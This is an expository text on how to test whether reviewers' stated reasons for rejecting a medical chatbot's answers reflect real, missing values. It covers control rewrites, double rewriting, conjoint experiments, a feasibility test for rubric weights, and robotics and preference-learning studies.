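effect = (edited − original) − (control − original)

Suppose reviewers accept the original 30% of the time, the edited version 55% and the control 38%. The edit raises acceptance by 25 percentage points and the control raises it by 8, so the estimated effect is 17 points.

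The original's acceptance rate cancels out, so the effect is 55 − 38. Testing the original is still useful because it shows how much rewriting alone improves acceptance.

If 200 reviewers judge each version, the standard error of the effect is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) = 0.049

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 7 to 27 points. With only 50 reviewers per version, it would run from −2 to 36, and the company couldn't rule out that the edit had no effect.

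An effect of 17 points also leaves most rejections unexplained. Reviewers rejected the control 62% of the time and the edited version 45% of the time, so removing the order prevented only about 27% of rejections. The interval applies to only this one answer. To learn about the chatbot in general, the company should edit many answers, calculate an effect for each, and base the interval on how much those effects vary.

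### Why the control matters

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The 14.9% figure therefore doesn't by itself show gender bias.

The size of the control rewrite matters too. When Yang and colleagues asked a smaller model whether patients could manage their symptoms at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from models, adding control paraphrases that matched the size of each edit. Only five of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

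Those experiments tested language models, but rewriting can also sway people. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had rewritten, especially when judging clarity and excitement. A company that uses a model to edit an answer may therefore improve it in ways the company didn't intend.

Control rewrites can also change an answer's meaning by accident. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked 282 model-rewritten claims and judged only 81.8% of them consistent in meaning with the original, though they often disagreed with one another. If a control rewrite accidentally makes the prostate answer worse, the effect of the edit will look larger than it is. Using several differently worded controls reduces this risk.

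### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) creates a control by editing a text twice. A language model rewrites the text to change one quality, then rewrites the result to change that quality back. The method compares the two rewrites with each other and ignores the original. For the prostate answer, the first rewrite would let the man choose, and the second would restore the order telling him what to do. If the model also tidies the grammar, it will probably do so in both rewrites.

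effect of the order = score with the order removed and restored − score with the order removed

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The model's accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the quality itself. The first assumption would fail if the model became curt whenever it put an order back.

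To test the method, the researchers chose a quality that shouldn't matter: whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. A reward model gave one of these reviews a score of −7.6. The rewriting model changed the opening to a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When the rewriting model restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the dataset, the error from rewriting once grew as they added more typos, while the estimate from rewriting twice stayed close to zero.

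RATE also suggested that some reward models seem to prefer long answers largely because of other qualities that long answers tend to have. All of these experiments measured models' scores, not people's judgments. The chatbot company could still use a twice-rewritten answer as its control, after checking that the restored order is as blunt as the original.

### What people preferred in edited pairs

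In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used double rewriting to test both people and models. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each quality, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The judges were online participants, except that the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves.

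| Version | Preferred by people | Preferred by reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| More jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |

The researchers also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Someone inferring principles from those choices might conclude that people slightly like jargon, but the edited pairs suggest they clearly dislike it. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that jargon often occurs with other qualities in ordinary answers, and that people may notice it more when it is the main difference. The second explanation is a reason for caution, because an edit can make people care about something they would normally overlook. The chatbot company partly avoids this by showing each reviewer only one version.

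### Removing a fault and inserting it

The company can also run the test in the opposite direction, by inserting an order into answers that reviewers accepted. Removing the order from rejected answers shows whether that is enough to make people accept them, and inserting one shows whether it is enough to make people reject an otherwise good answer. Both tests need a control rewrite.

Removing orders from rejected answers and inserting them into accepted ones can give different results. Suppose removing orders barely helps, but inserting them lowers acceptance from 80% to 55%, while a control rewrite leaves it at 80%. In that case, people do mind being told what to do, and the rejected answers probably had other serious faults. If removing orders helps but inserting them does little harm, the accepted answers may have gone to patients who had asked what to do.

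A 2022 project shows how much the direction can matter. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to edit one aspect of each: the food, service, ambiance or noise. An editor might turn praise for the service into a complaint, or remove any mention of it. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people rated how positive each text was on a scale of one to five stars.

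| Edit | Food | Service | Ambiance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint changed to praise | +1.84 | +0.98 | +0.93 | +0.72 |
| Complaint removed | +1.37 | +0.91 | +0.91 | +0.48 |
| Praise removed | −1.02 | −0.53 | −0.50 | −0.47 |

Removing a complaint about the service raised the rating by 0.91 stars, but removing praise for it lowered the rating by only 0.53. Deleting an order from the chatbot's output and adding a question about what the patient wants are also different edits, so the company should test them separately.

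Abraham and colleagues had some people make the edits and others rate the results. They then gave the same texts to a language model trained to predict the ratings, and its predictions changed by similar amounts (+1.90 for food and +0.75 for noise when a complaint became praise). But the raters judged how satisfied a customer sounded, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is good enough to send to a patient.

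*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) tested explanations of a reward model's scores in both directions. GPT-4o compared a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and suggested qualities that might account for the difference. For one reward model, adding the suggested quality to the low-scoring answer raised its score in 45.6% of cases, and removing it from the high-scoring answer lowered the score in 43.5%. Only 35.6% of the explanations passed both tests. The researchers then trained a small model to prefer explanations that had passed both tests, and its success rate on new answers rose to 48.4%. No people judged the edited answers, so the study measures how often GPT-4o misjudges a reward model and doesn't show how often reviewers misjudge themselves.

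### Varying several qualities at once

Social scientists use conjoint experiments to study choices that depend on many qualities. In these experiments, people compare descriptions whose details a computer has chosen at random. Market researchers have used the method since the early 1970s, and Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, worked out when its results show cause and effect.

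They cite an experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which of the three had mattered. In one of their own experiments, people acted as immigration officials and chose between two applicants. A computer randomly varied nine attributes, including education, profession, language skills and country of origin, and each person judged five pairs. Because of this randomization, the researchers can estimate the average effect of one attribute by comparing how often people choose applicants with different values of it.

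The chatbot company could vary whether an answer gives an order or a choice, whether it is warm or cold, and whether it is formal or chatty, making eight versions of each answer. The company could then measure the effect of each quality on the same scale and see whether that effect depends on the other qualities. It should leave out combinations that make no sense, as Hainmueller and colleagues did when they excluded doctors with no college education. For example, no version should invite a patient with sudden chest pain to think over the options.

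People in conjoint experiments usually make hypothetical choices. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared such choices with real votes. Some Swiss towns used to hold secret ballots on individual immigrants' citizenship applications, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In those votes, applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands.

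More than ten years later, the researchers showed 1,979 citizens from the same towns invented applicants with the same seven attributes. Of the five survey designs they tried, the best showed two applicants side by side in a table, and its estimated effects were on average within two percentage points of those in the real votes. This is encouraging, particularly as people might have hidden their prejudices in a survey. But the Swiss voters had little information beyond the leaflet, so their decision was easy to imitate. Patients who receive a worrying test result know much more about their own situation than any reviewer does.

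### Faults that hide each other

Suppose an answer about cholesterol tells a woman to start taking statins and is also cold. The company tests all four combinations and gets these acceptance rates:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an order | 30% | 33% |
| Offers a choice | 32% | 60% |

Replacing the order with a choice adds 2 points if the answer stays cold but 27 if it is warm. A company that edited only the order would see almost no effect and might wrongly dismiss the reviewers' complaint about it. Many reviewers would have rejected the answer for either fault alone, so fixing one wasn't enough.

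Opposite effects can also cancel out. If half the reviewers want to decide for themselves and the other half want clear instructions, offering a choice could raise acceptance by 20 points in the first group and lower it by 20 in the second. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an average effect close to zero doesn't show that a quality has little influence. Its method tests whether a quality matters at all, including in combination with others.

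### Edits that change several qualities

It is hard to change only one thing in a text. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that simple estimates can be badly biased because the quality under study is mixed up with the rest of the text. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* illustrates an edit for length by expanding a short sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version also has phrases such as "muscular fortification", so people who rejected it might have been objecting to the jargon.

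The prostate edit has a similar problem. "If you choose the biopsy" leaves the decision to the man, but it also sounds gentler and makes the biopsy seem less important. The company can have separate raters score each version for warmth and urgency without knowing which is which. It can also write several edits that offer a choice in different ways, including a brisk one. If all of them raise acceptance, gentleness is a less likely explanation.

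Strict rules for editors help too. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the model that edits a text must change only what it was asked to change, leaving even awkward phrasing alone. A second model reviews each rewrite, and automatic checks reject any that are less than 0.75 or more than 1.3 times as long as the original. The method of He and colleagues first has a model find the exact words that express a quality, then edits as little as possible beyond them. The chatbot company already has this information, because its form asks reviewers to highlight the words that led to each reason.

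Some qualities can't be isolated. If a reviewer complains that an answer overstates the certainty of a diagnosis, correcting this will also change the answer's accuracy, which is already a scored dimension. Coldness may be spread over every sentence, so removing it means rewriting the whole answer. The editing model in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* can declare an edit infeasible, and human editors should have the same option. The company should report how often editors use this option, because the results apply only to answers in which they could change one quality without changing others.

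### The group's reasons and one reviewer's reason

An effect of 17 points means that at least 17 in every 100 fresh reviewers would accept the edited version but reject the control. It doesn't show that the reviewer who wrote "decides for the patient" is one of them. That reviewer may have rejected the answer because it was cold, then rationalized the rejection by naming a fault that happens to bother other people. Conversely, a reviewer can honestly report a reason that few others share.

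Editing can reveal more about a reviewer who judges many answers. Suppose the company takes 40 answers on different subjects, randomly gives half of them an order and the other half a choice, and mixes them with ordinary work. The reviewer accepts six of the 20 with an order and 14 of the 20 with a choice, a difference of 40 percentage points with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 68. Because the company assigned the orders at random, a curt tone elsewhere in the answers is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the reviewer generally dislikes orders, but it can't prove that an order was the reason for one particular rejection, since the reviewer can't judge the same answer twice without the first reading affecting the second.

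### Why a failed test doesn't prove rationalization

If the edit makes no detectable difference, the reviewer may have invented the reason, or the edit may have been too subtle. Another fault may have been enough to cause rejection, as in the cholesterol example. The control may also have accidentally softened the order, which would hide part of the effect. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that a null result in their tests means only that an edit and a paraphrase had effects too similar to tell apart.

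A real influence can also be too weak to change a yes-or-no decision. Yang and colleagues asked models whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female consistently made the models lean less towards "professor", but rarely by enough to change the answer. The chatbot company could ask reviewers to rate each answer from 0 to 10 as well as accept or reject it. The ratings might show that reviewers dislike orders even if they don't usually reject an answer because of them.

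The company should also check that its test can detect a fault that certainly matters. It could plant a dangerous dose in an accepted answer and see whether acceptance drops sharply. If acceptance doesn't drop sharply, reviewers may not be reading carefully, and their indifference to orders is weak evidence.

To show that an effect is small, the company needs a narrow confidence interval around zero. With acceptance rates near 38%, an interval of plus or minus three percentage points requires about 2,000 reviewers per version. Even a result that precise describes only the average reviewer, and the one who complained may still have meant what they said.

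## Telling an omitted value from a change of weights

Suppose reviewers accept more of a chatbot's answers when the answers are edited to remove orders. Before the company adds a dimension for this, it should check whether different weights on accuracy, completeness and clarity would explain the reviewers' choices just as well. There is an exact test for this, but it assumes the scores are right and reviewers apply one consistent rule.

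### The feasibility test

For each choice, subtract the rejected answer's scores from the accepted answer's. The result, d, has one entry for each scored dimension. If the accepted answer has 9, 8 and 10 and the rejected one has 10, 9 and 9, then d = (−1, −1, +1). With weights w, the accepted answer's lead in the overall score is

w·d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

Reweighting explains all the choices if some set of weights makes w·d greater than zero for each one. The weights can be zero but not negative, since a negative weight would reward inaccurate or unclear answers.

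Jean Ville proved that no such weights exist exactly when we can multiply the d vectors by nonnegative numbers, not all zero, and add the results to get a vector with no positive entry.

Such a sum rules out every set of weights. Suppose two d vectors add up to (−2, −2, 0). Applying nonnegative weights to this sum gives zero or less. The result is also the sum of the two leads, so the leads can't both be positive.

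For the other direction, suppose every weighted average of the d vectors has at least one positive entry. Then the set of averages doesn't overlap the set of vectors with no positive entry. Both sets are closed and convex, and the set of averages is bounded, so a plane fits between them without touching either. So there is a vector w and a number c such that w·x > c for every average x, and w·y < c for every vector y with no positive entry. The zero vector is one such y, so c is positive. No entry of w can be negative. If w₁ were negative, for example, y = (−t, 0, 0) would make w·y larger than c for a big enough t. So w is a set of nonnegative weights, and w·d is positive for every choice.

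### When one choice is enough

For a single choice, the theorem implies that no weights work if and only if d has no positive entry, meaning the rejected answer scores at least as high as the accepted one on every dimension. Decision theorists call this dominance, though they usually also require the dominant option to be strictly better on at least one dimension. If a reviewer accepts an answer that scored 9, 8 and 8 over the prostate answer, which scored 10, 9 and 9, no reweighting can explain the choice.

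The company checked that the edited answers had the same scores as the controls, so d is (0, 0, 0) and every set of weights gives a tie. If those scores are right, different weights can't explain why reviewers accepted the edited answers 17 percentage points more often.

Most ordinary choices involve a trade-off, so d has at least one positive entry. Some set of weights can always explain any one such choice, even if it has to put all the weight on a dimension where the accepted answer is better. The company therefore has to look at several choices together to find a conflict.

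### Two choices that no weights explain

Suppose a reviewer compares two answers about a thyroid test and two about cholesterol. Each answer is scored for accuracy, completeness and clarity, which the objective weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

| Pair | Accepted | Rejected | d | Overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | (6, 8, 7) | (9, 7, 7) | (−3, +1, 0) | 6.8 against 8.0 |
| Cholesterol | (8, 5, 7) | (7, 8, 7) | (+1, −3, 0) | 6.9 against 7.3 |

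The objective scores the rejected answer higher both times. Weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 would explain the thyroid choice, and weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would explain the cholesterol choice. But the thyroid choice requires completeness to count more than three times as much as accuracy, while the cholesterol choice requires the reverse. The two d vectors sum to (−2, −2, 0), so by Ville's theorem no weights explain both.

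For hundreds of choices, a standard linear-programming solver can find the weights that make the smallest lead as large as possible. If that lead is positive, a change of weights can explain every choice. If not, the solver produces a combination of choices that proves no weights can. In that case, with three dimensions, some set of three or fewer choices conflicts, so analysts can read the explanations for those choices side by side.

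A fourth dimension could resolve the conflict. Suppose both accepted answers score 8 for leaving the decision to the patient and both rejected answers score 2. If the new dimension gets a weight of 0.2 and the old weights shrink to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, the accepted answers lead by 0.24 and 0.88. But any other quality that both accepted answers have more of could also resolve it, even a trivial one such as the number of commas.

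### Other reasons the test can fail

**Reviewers make mistakes.** One careless choice can make the test fail, and with hundreds of choices there will almost certainly be some. The remedy is to give each choice a slack variable, s, which measures how far the weights fall short of explaining it. The solver looks for weights that add up to 1 and minimize the total slack, subject to

w·d + s ≥ 0.1 and s ≥ 0

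for every choice. The 0.1 is the smallest lead that counts as a real preference.

Suppose the best weights leave 18 of 200 choices unexplained. To check whether mistakes could account for these, the company shows reviewers some of the pairs again a few weeks later, and they reverse 18% of their choices. That is the rate expected if reviewers slip at random 10% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). About 20 slips in 200 choices would then be normal, so the 18 exceptions alone are not evidence of an omitted value. But if reviewers complained in 15 of the 18 that the rejected answer "decides for the patient", random slips would be a poor explanation.

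**The scores may be wrong.** The thyroid and cholesterol example depends on the answers in each pair tying on clarity. If both accepted answers were slightly clearer, an objective that counted only clarity would explain both choices. The company should have doctors and another grader rescore the conflicting answers. It should also set minimum weights, because a medical chatbot shouldn't ignore accuracy. If accuracy and completeness must make up at least half of the total weight, the accepted answers would have to be more than one point clearer on average to resolve the conflict.

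Reviewers may weigh values differently depending on the question. They might care most about completeness when a patient has many options, and about accuracy when the patient asks about a dose. Analysts can sort the questions into types and test each type separately. They should choose the types before they look at the conflicts. Otherwise they could remove conflicts by splitting the questions into groups with only one choice each, and such a group passes the test unless the rejected answer dominates.

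**Reviewers may disagree with one another.** Suppose one reviewer ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The d vectors for these majority choices are A − B, B − C and C − A, which add up to zero whatever the dimensions are. Adding an omitted value therefore can't explain these majority choices, and the remedy is to test each reviewer's choices separately.

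Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that this creates a trade-off for reward models. A more detailed description of the answers loses less information, but it also exposes more cycles that no single score can fit. In their experiments, which included three real datasets, an intermediate level of detail often worked best. A poor fit to pooled choices can therefore indicate disagreement even when the description omits nothing.

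**Reviewers may not add up the scores.** A reviewer who judges an answer by its weakest quality would accept (7, 7, 7) over both (10, 5, 7) and (5, 10, 7). The d vectors are (−3, +2, 0) and (+2, −3, 0), which add up to (−1, −1, 0), so no weights can explain both choices. An objective that used the lowest of the three scores would explain them without a new dimension. Thresholds have similar effects, for example if a reviewer rejects any answer that scores below 6 for accuracy and ignores differences above that.

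A stricter test allows for all such rules, provided that a higher score never makes an answer worse. In the thyroid and cholesterol example, any such rule would have to satisfy

(7, 8, 7) ≥ (6, 8, 7) > (9, 7, 7) ≥ (8, 5, 7) > (7, 8, 7)

The two ≥ signs hold because the answer on the left is at least as good on every dimension, and the two > signs mark the reviewer's choices. The chain ends where it began, which is impossible, so thresholds and interactions can't explain these choices. An omitted value might explain them, but so might a slip, a scoring error or a reviewer who applies different rules to thyroid and cholesterol questions. By contrast, the choices of the reviewer who judges each answer by its weakest quality pass this stricter test.

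### Comparing models on held-out choices

With hundreds of imperfect choices, it is more useful to measure how much a candidate dimension improves predictions. The company fits two models to the same choices. One predicts them from accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the other also uses scores for leaving the decision to the patient. Both should be models that can learn thresholds and interactions, such as large collections of decision trees. Otherwise the candidate may improve predictions only by making up for an overly simple model of the old dimensions.

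The company then compares the models on choices it didn't use for fitting. All choices about the same question should go into the same part of the data. The grader that scores the candidate must not know which answers reviewers accepted.

Held-out choices are essential because adding a dimension can almost always improve the fit to the choices already examined. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives an example with jokes that an online community had voted up or down. A language model repeatedly revised how it wrote rubrics to separate popular jokes from unpopular ones. On the 48 jokes used for the revisions, the difference in average score between the two groups grew from 1.44 to 2.10 points on a ten-point scale. On 32 held-out jokes, the difference didn't grow. The revisions had favored "earned" surprise and "emotional truth" over puns, a preference that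 fitted only the original jokes, though it sounds sensible.

Suppose the chatbot company has 1,000 held-out choices. The old model predicts 71% of them correctly and the enlarged model 76%. The enlarged model is right and the old one wrong in 90 cases, and the reverse is true in 40. The net gain of 50 has a standard error of about √(90 + 40) ≈ 11, so a rough 95% interval for the improvement runs from 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points. With only 100 choices and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −2 to 12, so the candidate value might not improve prediction at all.

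Developers should also check whether the answers people choose tend to score higher on the candidate value. *PReMISE* (2026) notes that a criterion such as length can distinguish many pairs of answers even though the longer answer is chosen only about half the time. It keeps a criterion only if the chosen answer scores higher on it often enough. This rule could discard a real value that competes with an old one. If answers that leave the decision to the patient tend to be less complete, they may be chosen only half the time overall, but nearly always over equally complete answers. Comparing the old and enlarged models can detect such a value because the comparison takes completeness into account.

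Even a very good model will leave some choices unexplained. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) studied rubrics for the search service Yuanbao. The scores agreed with people on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs of search results. The study classifies only about a third of the disagreements as genuine misses. In the others, either the user's intent was unclear or the results partly satisfied it.

### Detecting a missing feature in robotics

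Roboticists have worked on a version of this problem since before the current interest in rubrics. They call a scored dimension a feature. When a person pushes a robot's arm away from its planned path, the software usually treats the push as a sign that the person wants different weights on its existing features.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, drop that assumption. Their software models the probability of a movement as proportional to

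e^(−β × cost)

where the cost depends on the weights. A large β means that people nearly always choose low-cost movements, and a β near zero means that their movements look random. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with the weights. If β is low for every set of weights, none of them explains what the person did. This is a version of the feasibility test that allows for noise.

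Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup. The software had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, for which there was no feature, confidence was low for all weights.

The method made mistakes in both directions. When the arm started from a different position, some people's movements away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the software inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Combining all the demonstrations lowered its confidence because, as in the thyroid and cholesterol example, a single demonstration could fit some set of weights even though no set fitted all of them well. A missing value can therefore go undetected when the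 company has few choices to analyze or when the value usually accompanies an existing dimension.

The opposite mistake occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The software had a feature for this, but it modeled people as dropping the arm to the table immediately, while most lowered it gradually. Individual demonstrations therefore looked poorly explained, although all 12 together pointed to the right weights. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

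For pushes during a task, the software uses a quicker calculation. It finds the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push, u. Its confidence is proportional to

1 / (|u|² − |u*|²)

If the only known feature is height above the table and someone pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller downward push would have had the same effect on height. Confidence that the person meant to change the height is then low, because they were probably trying to change something else.

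In another experiment with 12 people, this calculation reduced the harm from corrections that the known features couldn't explain, and it did no detectable harm when the features were adequate. For example, when people turned a tilted cup upright, software that always relied on its features wrongly changed the weight on distance from the table, while software that estimated its confidence in them mostly left that weight alone. The chatbot company risks the same kind of error if it automatically adjusts its weights after every rejection. Complaints about bossy answers could raise the weight on clarity.

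### Teaching the missing feature

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) added a way to teach the robot the missing feature. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the feature. The person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to a safe distance from it. A neural network learns a score that falls along each of these paths, using the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model. The software adds this score as a new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weights.

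With one feature missing, this approach recovered the intended objective more accurately than a neural network that learned directly from full demonstrations. It did so even when novices taught the feature in a simulator and the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot. When novices had to teach every feature from scratch, the approach had no reliable advantage.

The researchers told participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can work out what is missing. They also note that someone may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort. Respect for a patient's choice is hard to demonstrate for the same reason, but the company could ask reviewers to rank several rewrites of an answer from most to least bossy. The rankings would teach a grader what respect for a patient's choice is without asking reviewers how much it should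 count.

Sometimes the list of features is complete and only their weights are uncertain. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) identify features that people's demonstrations barely covered, then ask people to compare movements that differ on those features. In simulations with few questions, this method beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8%. It assumes that its list of candidate features includes everything that matters. For the chatbot, such questions could settle how reviewers weigh accuracy against completeness before anyone looks for a fourth dimension.

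### Language models that propose features

A language model can suggest what is missing without a physical demonstration. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) looks for changes in a person's behavior that the instructions don't explain. It then asks a language model for several preferences that might explain each change, and for the probability of each preference.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, built this idea into a loop:

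1. The software fits weights to the features it has and finds the best movement under those weights.
2. GPT-4o compares this movement with a person's demonstration and names one feature that might explain the difference.
3. GPT-4o writes code to measure the feature.
4. The software adds the feature, fits the weights again and checks whether the new best movement matches the demonstration. If not, the loop repeats.

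The researchers tested the results after moving the relevant objects, scoring movements from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When the missing feature was distance from a laptop, the method scored 0.93, compared with 0.61 when a language model proposed all the features and weights at once. When it was distance from a person, both methods scored 0.53. The experiments also used the true features to decide when to stop, but a developer looking for an omitted value doesn't have those. The researchers acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants.

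Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, use a similar loop to judge AI-generated images. They start with 256 pairs, fit weights to a set of written criteria, and drop the criteria that add little. A model then examines pairs that the weighted score still ranks wrongly and suggests which missing dimension explains people's choices. The method stops using a pair after selecting it four times, in case it is noisy or impossible to learn from. This avoids inventing criteria to explain people's mistakes, but it could discard a rare value that the model can't name.

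Both loops rightly adjust the weights before looking for something new. But their prompts then require the models to find something missing. GPT-4o has to name a new feature even if the person just made a clumsy movement, and the image model has to name a missing dimension even if people were applying a threshold. The chatbot company should let its model answer that nothing is missing.

A proposed criterion also needs to work on more than the pair that prompted it. *HeroFrame-Bench* (2026), which ranks images from films, tells a model that its current rubric can't separate two images and asks for one new criterion, which must state when it applies. Before adding the criterion, the method checks that the model still picks the same winner and tests the criterion on a set of images that look very different.

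### Proxies

A candidate that passes the held-out comparison may still be a proxy, which predicts choices only because it occurs alongside the quality people care about. Held-out choices from the same source as the others won't expose this. *Masked IRL* (2025) found that robot software can easily learn such accidental correlations even with a verbal instruction to guide it. Besides using edited pairs, the company can test the enlarged model on answers from a different chatbot, where the two qualities may not occur together.

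A candidate can also be a proxy for an existing dimension that the grader measures badly. Suppose answers that leave the decision to the patient also tend to explain the risks of each option, and the grader often misses those explanations when it scores completeness. The candidate would then improve predictions by supplying information about completeness. To check this, doctors can carefully score completeness for a sample of answers. If the candidate improves predictions by five percentage points with the grader's scores but only one with the doctors' scores, most of the gain came from compensating for the grader's errors on completeness.

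### Finer divisions of old dimensions

Some candidates are only parts of an old dimension. Suppose completeness is the average of two scores, one for listing the options and one for saying how long the patient can wait. A reviewer chooses between two answers with equal accuracy and clarity:

| | Options | Waiting time | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Rejected | 10 | 8 | 9 |

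The rejected answer dominates on the three original dimensions, so no weights can explain the choice. But if completeness is split into its parts, the chosen answer scores 4 lower on the list of options and 2 higher on waiting time, and the choice makes sense if waiting time counts more than twice as much as the list of options. So even dominance doesn't prove that the objective omits a value. Analysts should repeat the feasibility test with each dimension split into its parts before concluding that a value is missing.

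Dividing criteria more finely can matter a great deal. In the Yuanbao study, removing the detailed sub-criteria from the rubric cut agreement with people from 79.3% to 74.3%, while removing the weights cut it by only 0.3 percentage points. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports gains of up to eight percentage points over using only human-written rubrics when criteria were added during training. These gains show that the added criteria were useful, but some may have spelled out values that the original rubrics already covered.

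One way to tell the difference is to check whether the quality can change while every part of the old dimensions stays the same. Leaving out how long the man can wait makes an answer less complete by definition, so waiting time belongs under completeness and needs only its own weight there. "If you choose the biopsy, book it this week" gives the same medical facts as "Book the biopsy this week", just as fully and clearly, but it also leaves the decision to him, so that quality is an omitted value.

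## Separating shared values from individual reviewers' tastes

Suppose removing orders from the chatbot's answers raises acceptance by 17 percentage points, and reweighting the existing scored dimensions can't explain the increase. Nearly every reviewer might mind orders a little, or about one in six might reject every answer that contains one while the rest don't care. In the second case, adding a scored dimension for orders would change every patient's answers to suit a minority of reviewers.

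### A separate effect for each reviewer

A hierarchical logistic model can tell these cases apart. It extends the regression that Movva and colleagues used to link features with choices:

P(reviewer a prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β_a × z + γℓ))

β_a ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Let z be 1 if only answer 1 leaves the decision to the patient, −1 if only answer 2 does, and 0 otherwise. As before, ℓ is the difference in length, and the company can add differences in accuracy, completeness and clarity in the same way. We assume that each reviewer's own effect, β_a, follows a normal distribution, where μ is the average effect and τ measures how much reviewers differ.

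The table shows how often reviewers would pick the answer that leaves the decision to the patient if the two answers were otherwise equal.

| Pattern | μ | τ | How often reviewers pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared value | 1.5 | 0.3 | 71% to 89% for the middle 95% of reviewers |
| Divided tastes | 0 | 1.5 | 5% to 95% for the middle 95% of reviewers |
| Two clusters | 0.75 | 1.3 | 82% in one cluster, 18% in the other |

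A large μ with a small τ means that nearly all reviewers want the patient to decide. When μ is zero and τ is 1.5, the pooled choices split evenly and the quality looks irrelevant, yet about half of the reviewers choose whichever kind of answer they prefer at least 73% of the time. No single weight would suit all reviewers, so the company might let patients choose how directive the chatbot is.

In the two-cluster case, three quarters of reviewers have an effect of 1.5 and the other quarter −1.5. A normal distribution with the same μ and τ would imply that about a quarter of reviewers barely care, when all of them care. The company should plot the individual effects so it can see whether there are two humps. If there are, it can look for what separates the groups. For example, reviewers who have been seriously ill may want clearer instructions.

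The plot would also reveal a single reviewer with an unusual taste. If 39 of 40 reviewers have no effect and one has an effect of 3, μ is about 0.08 and τ about 0.47, values that could easily be mistaken for mild differences among all the reviewers.

Individual estimates are noisy, so the model pulls each one towards the average:

adjusted effect = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

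Here, s is the standard error of the reviewer's own estimate. Suppose μ is 0.8, τ is 0.5 and a reviewer's own estimate is 2. If s is 1, the adjusted effect is 1.04. If the reviewer judges many more answers and s falls to 0.25, the adjusted effect rises to 1.76. *PEBS* (2026) describes this approach, called partial pooling, as the classical fix for differences between raters. But partial pooling can hide a real minority taste when the reviewers who hold it have judged few answers.

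### What the model found in real choices

Movva and colleagues fitted this model to the Community Alignment dataset, estimating an effect for each reviewer and how much these effects varied beyond chance. Reviewers disagreed most about the use of prose instead of bulleted lists (μ = −0.37, τ = 0.42). Most preferred lists, but the model implies that 18% preferred prose. The next-largest τ was 0.22.

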